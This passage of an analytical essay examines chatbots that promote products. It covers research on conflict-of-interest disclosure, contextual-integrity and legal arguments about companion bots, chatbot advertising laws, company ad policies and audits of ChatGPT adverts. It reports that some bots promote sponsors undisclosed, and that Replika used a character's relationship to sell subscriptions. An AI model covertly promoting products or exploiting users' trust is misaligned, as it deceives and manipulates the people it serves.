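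A human Sam who has admitted to being paid might feel free to praise the shoes more warmly. Sam would have more to lose than an anonymous student adviser in a coin-jar experiment, because Dana would still be around if the shoes fell apart. But concern for reputation may not be enough to restrain Sam. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran coin-jar experiments with advisers who had reputations to protect, and they warn that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse. They add that it may be unnecessary where advisers must compete for clients.

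A bot presumably feels no guilt that a notice could relieve, but the people who write its instructions do. A product manager who would be uneasy about a hidden sponsor might approve much pushier wording once the word "Sponsored" was on the screen. Strategic exaggeration could also happen without anyone deciding on it. If labels reduced sales and the deployer kept adjusting the bot's wording to sell more, the bot might end up praising labelled products more strongly. The experiments used human advisers, so these predictions about bots would need testing.

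Other laboratory studies have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these studies are unrealistic, because disclosure works best when the experiment makes it obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Dana is unlikely to think Sam is lying on purpose, and she would be wrong to think so if the shoes are decent.

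A second opinion can help in favourable conditions. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study in which people gave conflicted advice less weight when they also had unconflicted advice. This seemed to work only when the two pieces of advice arrived together, each disclosed whether its author had a conflict of interest, and the conflicted advice was clearly biased. A deployer could meet at least the first two conditions by showing an unsponsored pair of shoes beside Padwell, with the price of each. This would automatically provide some of the neutral comparison that Maier and colleagues had users request as a table of flights.

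### Pressure on the listener

A notice can also make bad advice harder to refuse. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports this effect in a series of experiments with strangers. In the first, 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh worked in pairs, each with a chooser and an adviser. The chooser picked one of two dice to roll for a prize. Die A had better prizes, including a $20 Amazon voucher, and 98 percent of people preferred it in a pilot test. The adviser recommended a die and handed over the full list of prizes. Most advisers would get a roll of their own only if the chooser took die B. About half of these pairs were in a disclosure group, where the adviser had to write: "I get a die-roll myself if you choose die B."

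The chooser then decided in front of the adviser. When a conflicted adviser recommended die B, 53 percent of choosers who didn't know about the conflict took it, compared with 81 percent of those who did. Choosers still rated die A as more attractive, so they weren't confused about the prizes. On a five-point scale, those who knew about the conflict were less inclined to think the adviser had put the chooser's interests first (2.86 against 3.35), but they felt more uncomfortable about turning the recommendation down (3.14 against 2.57).

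The second experiment took place mostly among students in North Carolina, and the better die was worth more than twice as much as in the first. Disclosure raised compliance with the bad advice from 36 to 82 percent. These comparisons involved only 76 and 53 pairs, but the effect was large both times.

Once both people know that the adviser will gain, the disclosure sounds like a request for a favour, and refusing is like walking past a beggar who has just spoken to you. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect. *Insinuation Anxiety* (2018) identifies a second source of pressure: turning down advice after a disclosure can seem like accusing the adviser of corruption. This anxiety persisted whether the disclosure was voluntary or required by law, and whether the conflict of interest was large or small.

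The effect of a disclosure depends on who makes it. In a third experiment, 84 percent of choosers followed the bad advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict of interest, but only 52 percent did when they learned of it from a private note that the adviser didn't know about. Letting people decide in private, or change their minds later, also reduced the pressure to follow the advice.

A human Sam who discloses the payment can avoid some of this pressure by choosing a deal that pays for each mention rather than each sale. Sam has then already earned the money by the time Dana hears about the shoes, so she does Sam no favour by buying them. If the company pays for each sale, telling Dana "I get $20 if you buy them" is honest, but it also pressures her to buy the shoes as a favour to Sam.

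With the openly paid bot, Dana isn't facing an embarrassed person, and the money goes to a company. Both facts should weaken the pressure. The app's notice is also a little like the private note, though the note worked in secret and Sam presumably has access to the notice. A deployer could bring the pressure back by having the bot say "it helps keep me running when you buy something". That is a disclosure of sorts, but a user who is fond of the bot might buy the shoes for its sake.

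### Friends who knew about the buzz

Carl's research on real buzz agents is more encouraging. Working with BzzAgent, he surveyed the company's volunteers and the people they had talked to. About 75 percent of those people said it didn't matter that the speaker had a tie to a marketing company. Before BzzAgent began enforcing a disclosure rule, 37 percent hadn't known about the tie. About 5 percent of those who hadn't known reacted badly when they found out, while almost nobody who had known felt negative about it.

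*The role of disclosure in organized word-of-mouth marketing programs* (Carl, 2008) reports that when volunteers who promoted a product disclosed their part in a marketing program, their listeners were no less willing to ask about the product, use it or buy it. Listeners who knew rated the volunteers as more credible and told more people about the brand.

These surveys cover actual conversations, so they are more realistic than the dice experiment in a truck, but the volunteers weren't randomly assigned to disclose. They may have been most open with people who already trusted them, and Carl suggests that existing relationships explain part of the result. Strangers and acquaintances were the least likely to know about the volunteers' tie to BzzAgent, and more likely to mind when they hadn't known. BzzAgent also had a commercial interest in the finding that its business could survive disclosure,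 although the finding did little to justify its earlier secrecy.

Carl's results don't contradict those of Sah and colleagues. The choosers in Pittsburgh received advice that was plainly bad for them, from a stranger who gained only if they took it. BzzAgent's volunteers kept their samples whatever their friends did, and many liked the products. Disclosure probably does least harm when the advice is good and the adviser doesn't need a sale.

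The people in Carl's survey who didn't mind the speaker's tie to a sponsor said they wanted an honest opinion, useful information and a speaker who had their best interests at heart. A friend can admit to having a sponsor and still offer all three. A bot can offer useful information, but it doesn't care about the listener's interests, so its users have less reason to be relaxed about a sponsor than the people in the survey had.

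### Labels in chatbot answers

The best-known early experiment on disclosure by chatbots tested the effect of revealing that the seller was a bot, rather than that it was promoting a product. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive a sales call from a person or a chatbot. A chatbot that didn't reveal it was a bot sold as well as skilled staff and four times as well as inexperienced staff. When it said so at the start, purchases fell by more than 79.7 percent. Customers became curt and thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

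That drop doesn't predict what would happen if Sam revealed a sponsor, because Dana has known from the first day that Sam is a program. Customers with more experience of AI also reacted less strongly, and far more people have that experience now than in 2019. The timing of disclosure is more relevant. According to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, some customers learned the truth only after the conversation or after buying something. Luo and colleagues found that late disclosure reduced the effect on sales, and called this fortunate. But late disclosure is worse for the customer, because information that arrives after a purchase can't help her decide whether to make it.

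For *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 48 people in April 2025. They found that 64.6 percent considered adverts in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4.2 percent considered them acceptable. Several worried that they would overlook hidden adverts because they trusted the AI. The sample is tiny, and many people have got used to labelled adverts since. Xu and colleagues propose that the chatbot should write its answer first, and that separate software should then insert prewritten adverts without changing the answer or the adverts. The platform could check each advert beforehand and mark exactly where it begins and ends.

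In *LLMAdBench*, published in September 2026, Ai, Liu and colleagues studied where people prefer chatbots to place adverts. They took 258 real chatbot conversations, matched each answer with a relevant advert, and made four versions, with the advert before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. In one example, a user asks about the Booking app and the advert recommends its rival, Expedia. Twelve students and researchers compared the versions in pairs, once with the advert labelled "Sponsored" and once without the label. They answered six questions about each pair, including which version read more smoothly, which felt less manipulative and which they preferred overall, for a total of 18,576 judgements.

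The researchers used these to calculate a preference score for each position. The four scores add up to 1, so each would be 0.25 if people had no preference. Without a label, people most liked the advert late in the answer (0.352), followed by after the answer (0.281). With a label, the order reversed, with 0.364 for after the answer and 0.252 for late in the answer. People liked the advert least when it came first, with or without a label.

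Participants were never asked to compare a labelled advert with an unlabelled one, so the study doesn't show which they prefer. It also can't show how many would notice an unlabelled advert, because they knew from the questions that there was one. They probably liked unlabelled adverts inside the answer because the text read smoothly. Liking them for that reason is not the same as agreeing to hidden advertising, although a deployer might be tempted to treat it as agreement.

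When adverts were labelled, the place after the answer was also where people thought they would be most likely to click if they had to choose one. A deployer that labels its adverts would therefore seem to lose nothing by keeping them apart from the advice. However, Ai and colleagues asked about imagined clicks on short adverts and did not measure actual clicks or purchases.

### Labels that change nobody's choice

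An honest label may make little difference to what people buy. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most readers who were given both a warning and a label still chose a sponsored title. A deployer might conclude that labels are pointless, particularly if most people don't mind undisclosed promotion. According to an article from the University of St. Thomas, ethicists loudly condemned early stealth marketing, while undergraduates, its main targets, were largely indifferent.

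But people can be owed a label even if they will ignore it. A host who has made soup with chicken stock should tell her guests, even if they all turn out to be happy to eat it. She doesn't know in advance who would refuse, and it isn't for her to decide that the stock doesn't matter to them. Loewenstein and colleagues, who did much of the research on how disclosure backfires, still call it "inherently desirable" because people deserve accurate information for their decisions. Averages can also hide the few people who do mind, such as the 5 percent in Carl's survey who felt bad when they found out.

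The coin-jar experiment makes this reply harder to defend. The estimators who knew about the conflict ended up with less money, and some might have preferred not to know. If a notice makes people worse off, respect for them and concern for their welfare seem to conflict. However, the estimators lost money largely because the advisers chose to exaggerate more. An adviser can't fairly excuse keeping quiet by saying that he would have misled people even further if he had told them. A deployer also controls how hard its bot pushes and how the notice sounds, so it can usually be honest without doing the extra damage.

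The respect argument supports only notices that people can be expected to see. Readers who choose the product after noticing a label have used the information as they saw fit, but many people in Tang's experiment never noticed the label and so couldn't use it. A deployer that knows many of its own users miss the label can't honestly claim to have told them. It owes Dana a fair chance to know about the payment, and a small grey word that she overlooks doesn't give her that chance.

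Disclosing a promotion doesn't fulfill every duty to users, even if all of them see the notice. Loewenstein and colleagues warn against letting disclosure replace more effective measures, such as removing the conflict of interest. Labeling a payday loan as a paid promotion would not make it a good suggestion for someone in serious money trouble.

### Does the friendliness look insincere?

Someone who says "I'm paid to tell you this" may sound less like a friend, though the experiments seem to disagree on this. In Tuk and colleagues' study of Paul and his magazine coupon, students on the whole thought him more sincere if he had told them about his reward. But in a study described by Loewenstein and colleagues, people playing patients listened to a recorded doctor recommend one of two treatments, and those who also heard him say he would gain financially trusted him less and were less likely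 to say they would consult him again.

The two studies made different comparisons. Everyone who read about Paul eventually found the coupon, so he had either owned up or been caught. The patients who heard no disclosure never learned about the doctor's money. Together, the results suggest that advisers keep more trust by owning up than by being caught, but lose none if nobody discovers the secret. Covert promotion by a bot is hard to discover, so the deployer has a strong reason to risk keeping it secret.

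Whether losing some trust is bad for Dana depends on whether that trust was justified. Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that lower trust could be seen as the purpose of disclosure. But suppose the human Sam is fond of her, and she concludes from the notice that Sam was only ever interested in the money. The notice has then harmed her by leading her to replace a true belief with a false one. Sam can repair some of that harm by continuing to turn up when there is nothing to sell.

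The bot has no such fondness for her to misjudge. If she came to believe that Sam cared about her, a notice that weakens that belief corrects a mistake the deployer encouraged. If she never believed it, the notice may make her enjoy the conversations less, just as viewers enjoy a film less when a character turns a drinks can so that its label faces the camera. That loss is small, but it comes from the deployer's decision to sell the mention. Hiding the sponsor would preserve her enjoyment only by keeping from her something she would want to know.

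She could also become too suspicious. If Sam tells her to see a doctor because her feet have hurt for a month, she might wonder whether a clinic is paying for the advice and put off going. A vague notice on the first day makes this more likely, because it casts doubt on everything Sam says. The deployer can reduce this risk by marking every paid tip and promising that nobody has paid for the rest, if that is true.

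## The line between commercial and personal conversation

Some critics object to promotion by friendly bots because they think a conversation about someone's health, marriage or bad day is the wrong place to sell, even with a disclosure notice. Karen Bollaert's eye gel didn't belong at a wake for the same reason.

### Norms that belong to a setting

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in *Privacy in Context* (2009), supports this objection. Nissenbaum, a philosopher who also helped develop the account of manipulation as hidden influence, describes social life as made up of settings such as health care, education and friendship, each with its own norms for what people may say and who may pass it on. Whether someone has broken a norm depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared,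 for example in confidence or for sale.

If a patient tells her doctor about a lump, he can tell a specialist, because that is how medicine works. If he tells her employer, he breaks the norms of medicine, even though the information is accurate and she gave it to him willingly.

Nissenbaum favors existing norms by default, but she thinks a new practice can be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better. A deployer could therefore argue that promotions improve companionship, perhaps by funding it for people who couldn't otherwise afford it.

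When a bot promotes shoes to Dana, her complaint about her feet goes to whatever system picks the promotion, and she receives a sales message. Nissenbaum's theory is about flows of information, so it applies most directly to the use of the complaint. Showing that the sales message is also a wrong requires a further argument, which Mauricio Figueroa, a law lecturer at Durham University, tries to provide.

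### Figueroa's argument

Figueroa begins by observing that people talk to companion bots for reassurance, intimacy or company, and speak accordingly. They aren't bargaining, and they don't expect the bot to be selling anything. Companies encourage this by marketing the bots as friends, but people had such expectations before the industry existed. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she used ELIZA, an early chatbot he had written, though she knew it was a program.

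Figueroa argues that people rely on the setting to interpret what they hear. A warm tone and a question about someone's day normally signal that the speaker isn't after anything. A chatbot that promotes a product in the same tone uses those signals to sell. His main claim is that this changes the whole conversation. What the user took to be support has become partly a sales channel, even if every statement about the product is accurate.

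In one of his examples, a user tells a companion chatbot that he is stressed, and it suggests a mindfulness app. In another, a bereaved user talks to a "ghostbot", a program that imitates a dead person, and it nudges her to buy things that remind her of the person she has lost. In a third, a user admits to low self-esteem, and the chatbot sympathizes and then recommends a beauty product.

The mindfulness app is the least troubling of these, since it might help and a human friend might well suggest it. The ghostbot is much worse. Suppose it imitates a widow's husband and recommends a brand of photo album. She may take the suggestion as something he would have said, when a sponsor has paid to use his voice and he can't object or correct her.

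Figueroa concludes that the law should prohibit undisclosed promotion in such conversations. He thinks this would extend existing legal principles. In 1997 the Federal Trade Commission acted against the cartoon Joe Camel cigarette campaign, which Figueroa reads as an objection to disguising a sales pitch as children's entertainment. A 2010 American law restricts offers from a second company that appear just after an online purchase and look like part of the same checkout. In both cases people had reason to think that no one was selling to them, or at least that no second company was.

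He sometimes asks for more than a ban on secrecy. Near the end of the article he proposes an amendment that would keep all advertising out of the dialogue and the bot's persona, even an honest "Padwell pays the company that runs me to suggest them". A ban on undisclosed advertising is much easier to defend, because the case against deception already supports it. The broader ban depends on the claim that selling spoils personal conversation even when everyone knows about it.

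In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, also published as *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), some participants were shocked to find adverts in a chatbot's replies. One asked it, "what? are you advertising products to me?" Another asked whether it was a "spokesbot" for a brand it had mentioned three times. These people were using a general assistant for everyday tasks, so the expectation of advice that no advertiser has paid for doesn't seem limited to companion chatbots.

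But if most free bots carried promotions for five years, users might come to expect them, and an argument based only on expectations would fail. Under that argument, a company could make its conduct acceptable by persuading others to copy it. Nissenbaum's second test is useful here because it concerns whether the new practice serves the purpose of the conversation. A lonely man who learns to suspect his companion of selling has lost some of what he came for, even if he is used to the promotions.

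### Mixed conversations

Many conversations with a bot are hard to classify as commercial or personal. If Dana asks Sam which running shoes to buy, she has raised the subject of shopping, and a labelled offer beside the answer isn't much of an intrusion. But she is asking for a friend's opinion, so a hidden payment misleads her at least as much as it would if the subject had come up by chance. If she only says that her feet hurt, she may want sympathy, a doctor or new shoes. The bot can ask which, and it shouldn't assume she wants shoes because a sponsor sells them.

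Paying for a companion app doesn't mean agreeing to hidden sponsors, any more than it does with Dana's hairdresser, although a deployer could say that the fee made the setting commercial from the start. Even open selling can be out of place. A funeral home may run a bereavement group for a fee and also sell headstones. The families know that it is a business, but they would be right to object if the woman leading the group recommended a particular headstone while someone was crying. She could just tell them where the showroom is.

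A companion app can list its prices on a billing page or tell users plainly that their free messages have run out. Replika crossed the line when it sent Claire Boine a blurred selfie and asked her to subscribe to see it, because the request came from the character and used her relationship with it to sell the subscription. Replika was openly selling its own product, so a rule limited to undisclosed sponsors would not cover this case.

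The hardest conversations to classify are those that move between commercial and personal. Suppose a man asks an assistant to compare tents. Halfway through, he mentions that he had planned the trip with his wife, who left last week. He talks about her for ten minutes and then asks which tent is lighter. A rule that classifies whole apps as commercial or personal can't handle this. The rule would have to apply to each part of the conversation, so that labelled tent adverts could appear during the comparison and stop when he starts talking about his wife. When the deployer's software can't determine which kind of conversation it is, it should treat it as personal, because the sponsor loses very little from a missed tent advert.

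Advertisers aren't entitled to use everything he has said just because he has started shopping again. The assistant may reasonably remember that he is now travelling alone and suggest a smaller tent, because that helps with what he asked. If an advertising system used the separation to show him dating services or holidays for the newly single, the company would be using the same information outside the setting in which he gave it. That would breach contextual integrity even if no human read the conversation and every advert was labelled.

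Human friends also mix commercial and personal conversation. A friend might recommend a plumber at a funeral or sell another friend a car. People mostly manage this with tact, and a friend who misjudges the moment can see it in the other person's face. A bot has only text or voice to judge by, and its deployer has to write rules in advance for millions of conversations, so the bot needs to keep promotion further from personal conversation than a friend would.

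### Adults who would accept the promotions

A ban on undisclosed promotion overrides few choices, since people can't choose something they don't know about. But an adult who finds labels annoying might accept a free companion on the terms that it will sometimes promote products without saying when. A ban would prevent that bargain, though she would lose little, because labelled adverts could pay for the same service. An exemption for such agreements would also be easy to abuse, since every deployer could put one in its terms and claim that its users had agreed.

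The broader ban, which also covers disclosed promotion, would restrict adults more seriously. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reports that most of the consultancy's panel would put up with adverts in return for free access to AI tools, though panel members were wary of anything that blurred the line between help and paid promotion. A ghostbot user might welcome a labelled offer to print her husband's letters as a book. It seems presumptuous to tell her she can't have it because her conversations ought to be non-commercial.

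But users who depend on the bot are less free to refuse. A reasonable compromise is to keep promotion out of personal conversation by default and let adults turn it on, provided they can refuse without losing the companion they already have. Children shouldn't have this option, and deployers shouldn't be allowed to time promotions to a user's distress. This gives Figueroa most of what he wants without assuming that everyone wants the same thing from a bot.

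### Present law

American law already covers much undisclosed promotion through the FTC endorsement guides, which Engle applied to secretly paid friends in 2006. The 2023 revision describes an endorser as someone or something that is, or appears to be, an individual, group or institution. That wording is broad enough to include a fictional character on a screen, so a bot's lack of opinions is probably no defence. The revised guides also say that a disclosure should be difficult to miss, and unavoidable in interactive media such as apps, so a line in the terms of service wouldn't be enough.

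The guides aren't binding rules. They explain how the FTC applies the general ban on deceptive practices, and the agency would still have to prove deception in each case. Figueroa adds that in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's main way to recover money for consumers. He thinks the agency should instead use its neglected power to write specific rules. The guides also barely cover obviously paid promotions, however badly timed they are.

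The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive deals with hidden selling more explicitly. Under Article 7(2), a trader misleads by omission if it fails to identify the commercial intent of a practice when this isn't already apparent from the context. The omission must also be likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision about a transaction that they otherwise wouldn't have made. The EU's top court interprets such decisions broadly, even counting the decision to enter a shop. Figueroa considers this article the best legal basis for action against companion bots with hidden sponsors. A regulator would still need some evidence that the secrecy affects what people do, but in the secretly paid case, Dana's decision to look at Padwell's website might be enough.

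Annex I of the directive lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator doesn't have to show any effect on the consumer. Two of them come close to covert promotion:

- Point 11 bans paid promotion in the editorial content of the media unless the content makes the payment clear. The drafters were thinking of magazine articles that are really adverts. Sam's advice resembles such an article, but it isn't certain that a court would call a private chat "editorial content in the media".
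- Point 22 bans falsely creating the impression that a trader isn't acting for business purposes, or falsely posing as a consumer. The second part fits the secretly paid human almost perfectly. It fits the bot less well, since Dana knows that a company runs Sam. A regulator would have to argue that the false impression concerns this particular remark.

A later addition, point 11a, bans search results that conceal paid placement. It might cover Dana's request for the best running shoes, but calling "my feet hurt" a search query would be a stretch. The directive probably already prohibits the secretly paid bot, although Article 7(2) is a safer basis for that conclusion than the list.

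The newer laws written for chatbots mostly address a different secret, namely that the bot is a machine.

| Law | Bots covered | Telling users it is an AI | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2025 | Companion chatbots | Required if a reasonable person could take the bot for a human | No specific rule |
| New York, 2025 | AI companions | Required at the start and at least every three hours of continued use | No specific rule |
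| Utah, 2025 | Mental health chatbots | Required before first use, after a week's absence and whenever the user asks | Adverts need a clear label and disclosure of the sponsor; what the user says may not be used to target them |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI systems that deal directly with people | Required unless obvious | No specific rule |

California and New York also require companies to have procedures for users who talk about suicide. Browning (2026) describes wrongful-death suits over companion bots in several states, which helps explain why legislators started with that risk. In spring 2026, Figueroa found that neither state's law covered conversational advertising and that the work of banning it "remains undone". A deployer could satisfy both laws by telling Dana every three hours that Sam is a program, without ever mentioning the shoe company, though it would still risk action by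 the FTC.

Utah's law comes much closer to what Figueroa and Nissenbaum would want. It regulates both the adverts users see, which must be labelled, and the use of what they tell the bot. The company may not use a person's words to decide whether to show an advert, which product to advertise or how to present it, though it may use them to decide whether to show an advert for the chatbot itself. The bot may also refer someone to a licensed therapist. But the law covers only bots that offer something like therapy, or that a reasonable person would believe can help with a mental health condition. It would protect Figueroa's stressed user if he confided in a therapy bot, but might not if he told the same thing to a bot sold as a friend.

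The EU may go further than policing individual hidden adverts. Goutbeek wants the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act, which was expected in the second half of 2026, to deal with the incentives behind advertising-funded AI before they become entrenched.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that combining advertising with AI was "uniquely unsettling", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). In January 2026 the company announced that it would try adverts in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promised that adverts would be labelled and separate, that they wouldn't influence answers, and that advertisers wouldn't see conversations. It also promised to keep adverts away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics".

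The first adverts appeared in the United States on 9 February, below answers on the free and cheapest paid plans. By the end of August they had reached more than 40 countries and were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The company also said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. It didn't explain what these would be, but in advertising "native" usually means the promotion resembles the material around it.

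OpenAI later relaxed its rules on sensitive topics. According to the change log in its *Ad policies* (2026), in April the company stopped blocking adverts by default from conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. In July it set out which health and financial advertisers could apply for approval, including sellers of personal loans in the United States, and in August it began accepting American legal services. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reported in August that the launch announcement still contained the original promise about regulated topics, although OpenAI had updated that page three times for other reasons. A user who read only the announcement would have had an outdated idea of where adverts could appear.

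In other respects the policy comes surprisingly close to Figueroa's line. The version of 20 November rules out adverts in conversations that show grief, loneliness, relationship distress, serious financial hardship or unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. It also requires adverts to be clearly distinguishable from ChatGPT, and allows the company to remove those that imitate ChatGPT's voice. If the system worked, it would protect the bereaved user in Figueroa's example. It might not protect the stressed one, because ordinary stress may not count as serious enough, and a passing reference to a sensitive matter doesn't necessarily block adverts. Dana's mention of sore feet probably wouldn't block them either, so a labelled shoe advert could appear below ChatGPT's sympathetic reply.

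OpenAI places fewer limits on using what people say. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says the system uses the current conversation to choose adverts and, if personalisation is on, can also use past chats and stored memories. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model interprets what a user wants over several turns before the system runs an auction. Users can switch off personalisation, but the system will still use the current chat to choose adverts. To avoid adverts altogether, they can pay for a higher plan or accept fewer messages and lose features such as image generation.

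Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks, which protects Dana by keeping her words from the shoe company. In Nissenbaum's terms, though, the promise restricts who receives the information but not what OpenAI itself may do with it. Dana mentioned her feet to get help, and OpenAI used the remark to sell advertising space. An advertiser that aims an advert at people with foot pain may also be able to guess something about a person who clicks on it. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises safeguards against very narrow targeting, which would reduce this risk if they are strict enough.

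Meta draws the line in almost the opposite place. In October 2025 it announced that, from that December, it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise adverts and other content on its apps. In its example, someone who chats about hiking might later see adverts for hiking boots. Meta can therefore use a conversation to target adverts even if the conversation contains none. It said it wouldn't use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and a few other sensitive subjects in this way, but loneliness and divorce weren't on the list. The change didn't initially apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Elsewhere, people who used Meta's AI had no way to opt out.

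Anthropic has made the strictest promise. In February 2026, its *Claude is a space to think* said that Claude would show no sponsored links beside conversations, that advertisers wouldn't influence its answers, and that it wouldn't place third-party products users hadn't asked for. The company's example was a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without adverts can look for the cause, while one with adverts also has to consider whether there is something to sell. Claude could still help people shop, as long as the user starts it and not an advertiser. This is a sensible way to handle requests for product advice, and it would let Dana ask about running shoes without letting Padwell bring them up.

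The promise also suits Anthropic's business, which earns its money from subscriptions and corporate customers, and the company used the contrast with OpenAI in its Super Bowl advertising. Anthropic hasn't ruled out a change, but it says it will be open about its reasons if it ever needs to revisit the policy. A promise to Anthropic's own users also doesn't settle what happens when another company builds a product on its models. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, Claude usually didn't disclose the sponsorships of a fictional travel site.

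All these policies are voluntary, and a company can change them quickly. But a company that breaks a published promise may be deceiving its customers in the ordinary legal sense, which gives regulators grounds to act, especially if the promise was specific.

### What outside audits have found

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published the first detailed audit of ChatGPT's adverts in August 2026. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they set up 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and ethnic groups, ran more than 127,000 conversations from 335 prompts, and collected 3,602 adverts from 191 advertisers. The adverts were clearly separate from the answers, as OpenAI had promised, and mostly promoted a company rather than a particular product.

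Accounts linked to lower median household incomes were more likely to receive adverts. Each extra $1,000 of income was associated with about 2 percent lower odds, or roughly 18 percent lower for an extra $10,000. There was no significant difference by race, though the sample was too small to rule one out. The researchers couldn't explain the income pattern and didn't conclude that OpenAI was targeting poorer people. But people with more money can also pay to avoid adverts, so if the pattern holds for real users, conversation without selling could become available mainly to better-off people.

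SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, a report from a firm that sells advert-tracking software, examined about 50,000 shopping-related prompts collected in July. About one in seven adverts were off-topic, rising to more than half in the relationships category. An irrelevant advert is less likely to exploit what someone has just confided, but it still interrupts the conversation. ChatGPT showed adverts on 28.69 percent of healthcare prompts. Search Engine Journal rightly warned that this doesn't show a breach of OpenAI's rules, because the prompts were commercial questions, not people describing their own illnesses.

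SE Ranking also found that in 96.37 percent of cases the advertiser wasn't among the sources cited in the answer. This is weak evidence that the answers are independent of the advertising, because a chatbot can favour a brand without citing its website. OpenAI says that ChatGPT can't see the adverts by default, which should help prevent the bias found when models read drug adverts. To check for hidden favouritism, an auditor would need to compare answers to the same question before and after a company started paying.

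*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found no publicly documented commercial system with an open auction for sponsored content inside the text of an answer. But a private deal between a deployer and a sponsor wouldn't need an auction and wouldn't appear in public documents. The two audits looked at a general assistant that labels its adverts. They didn't test companion apps, where promotion in the bot's own voice would be harder to recognise.
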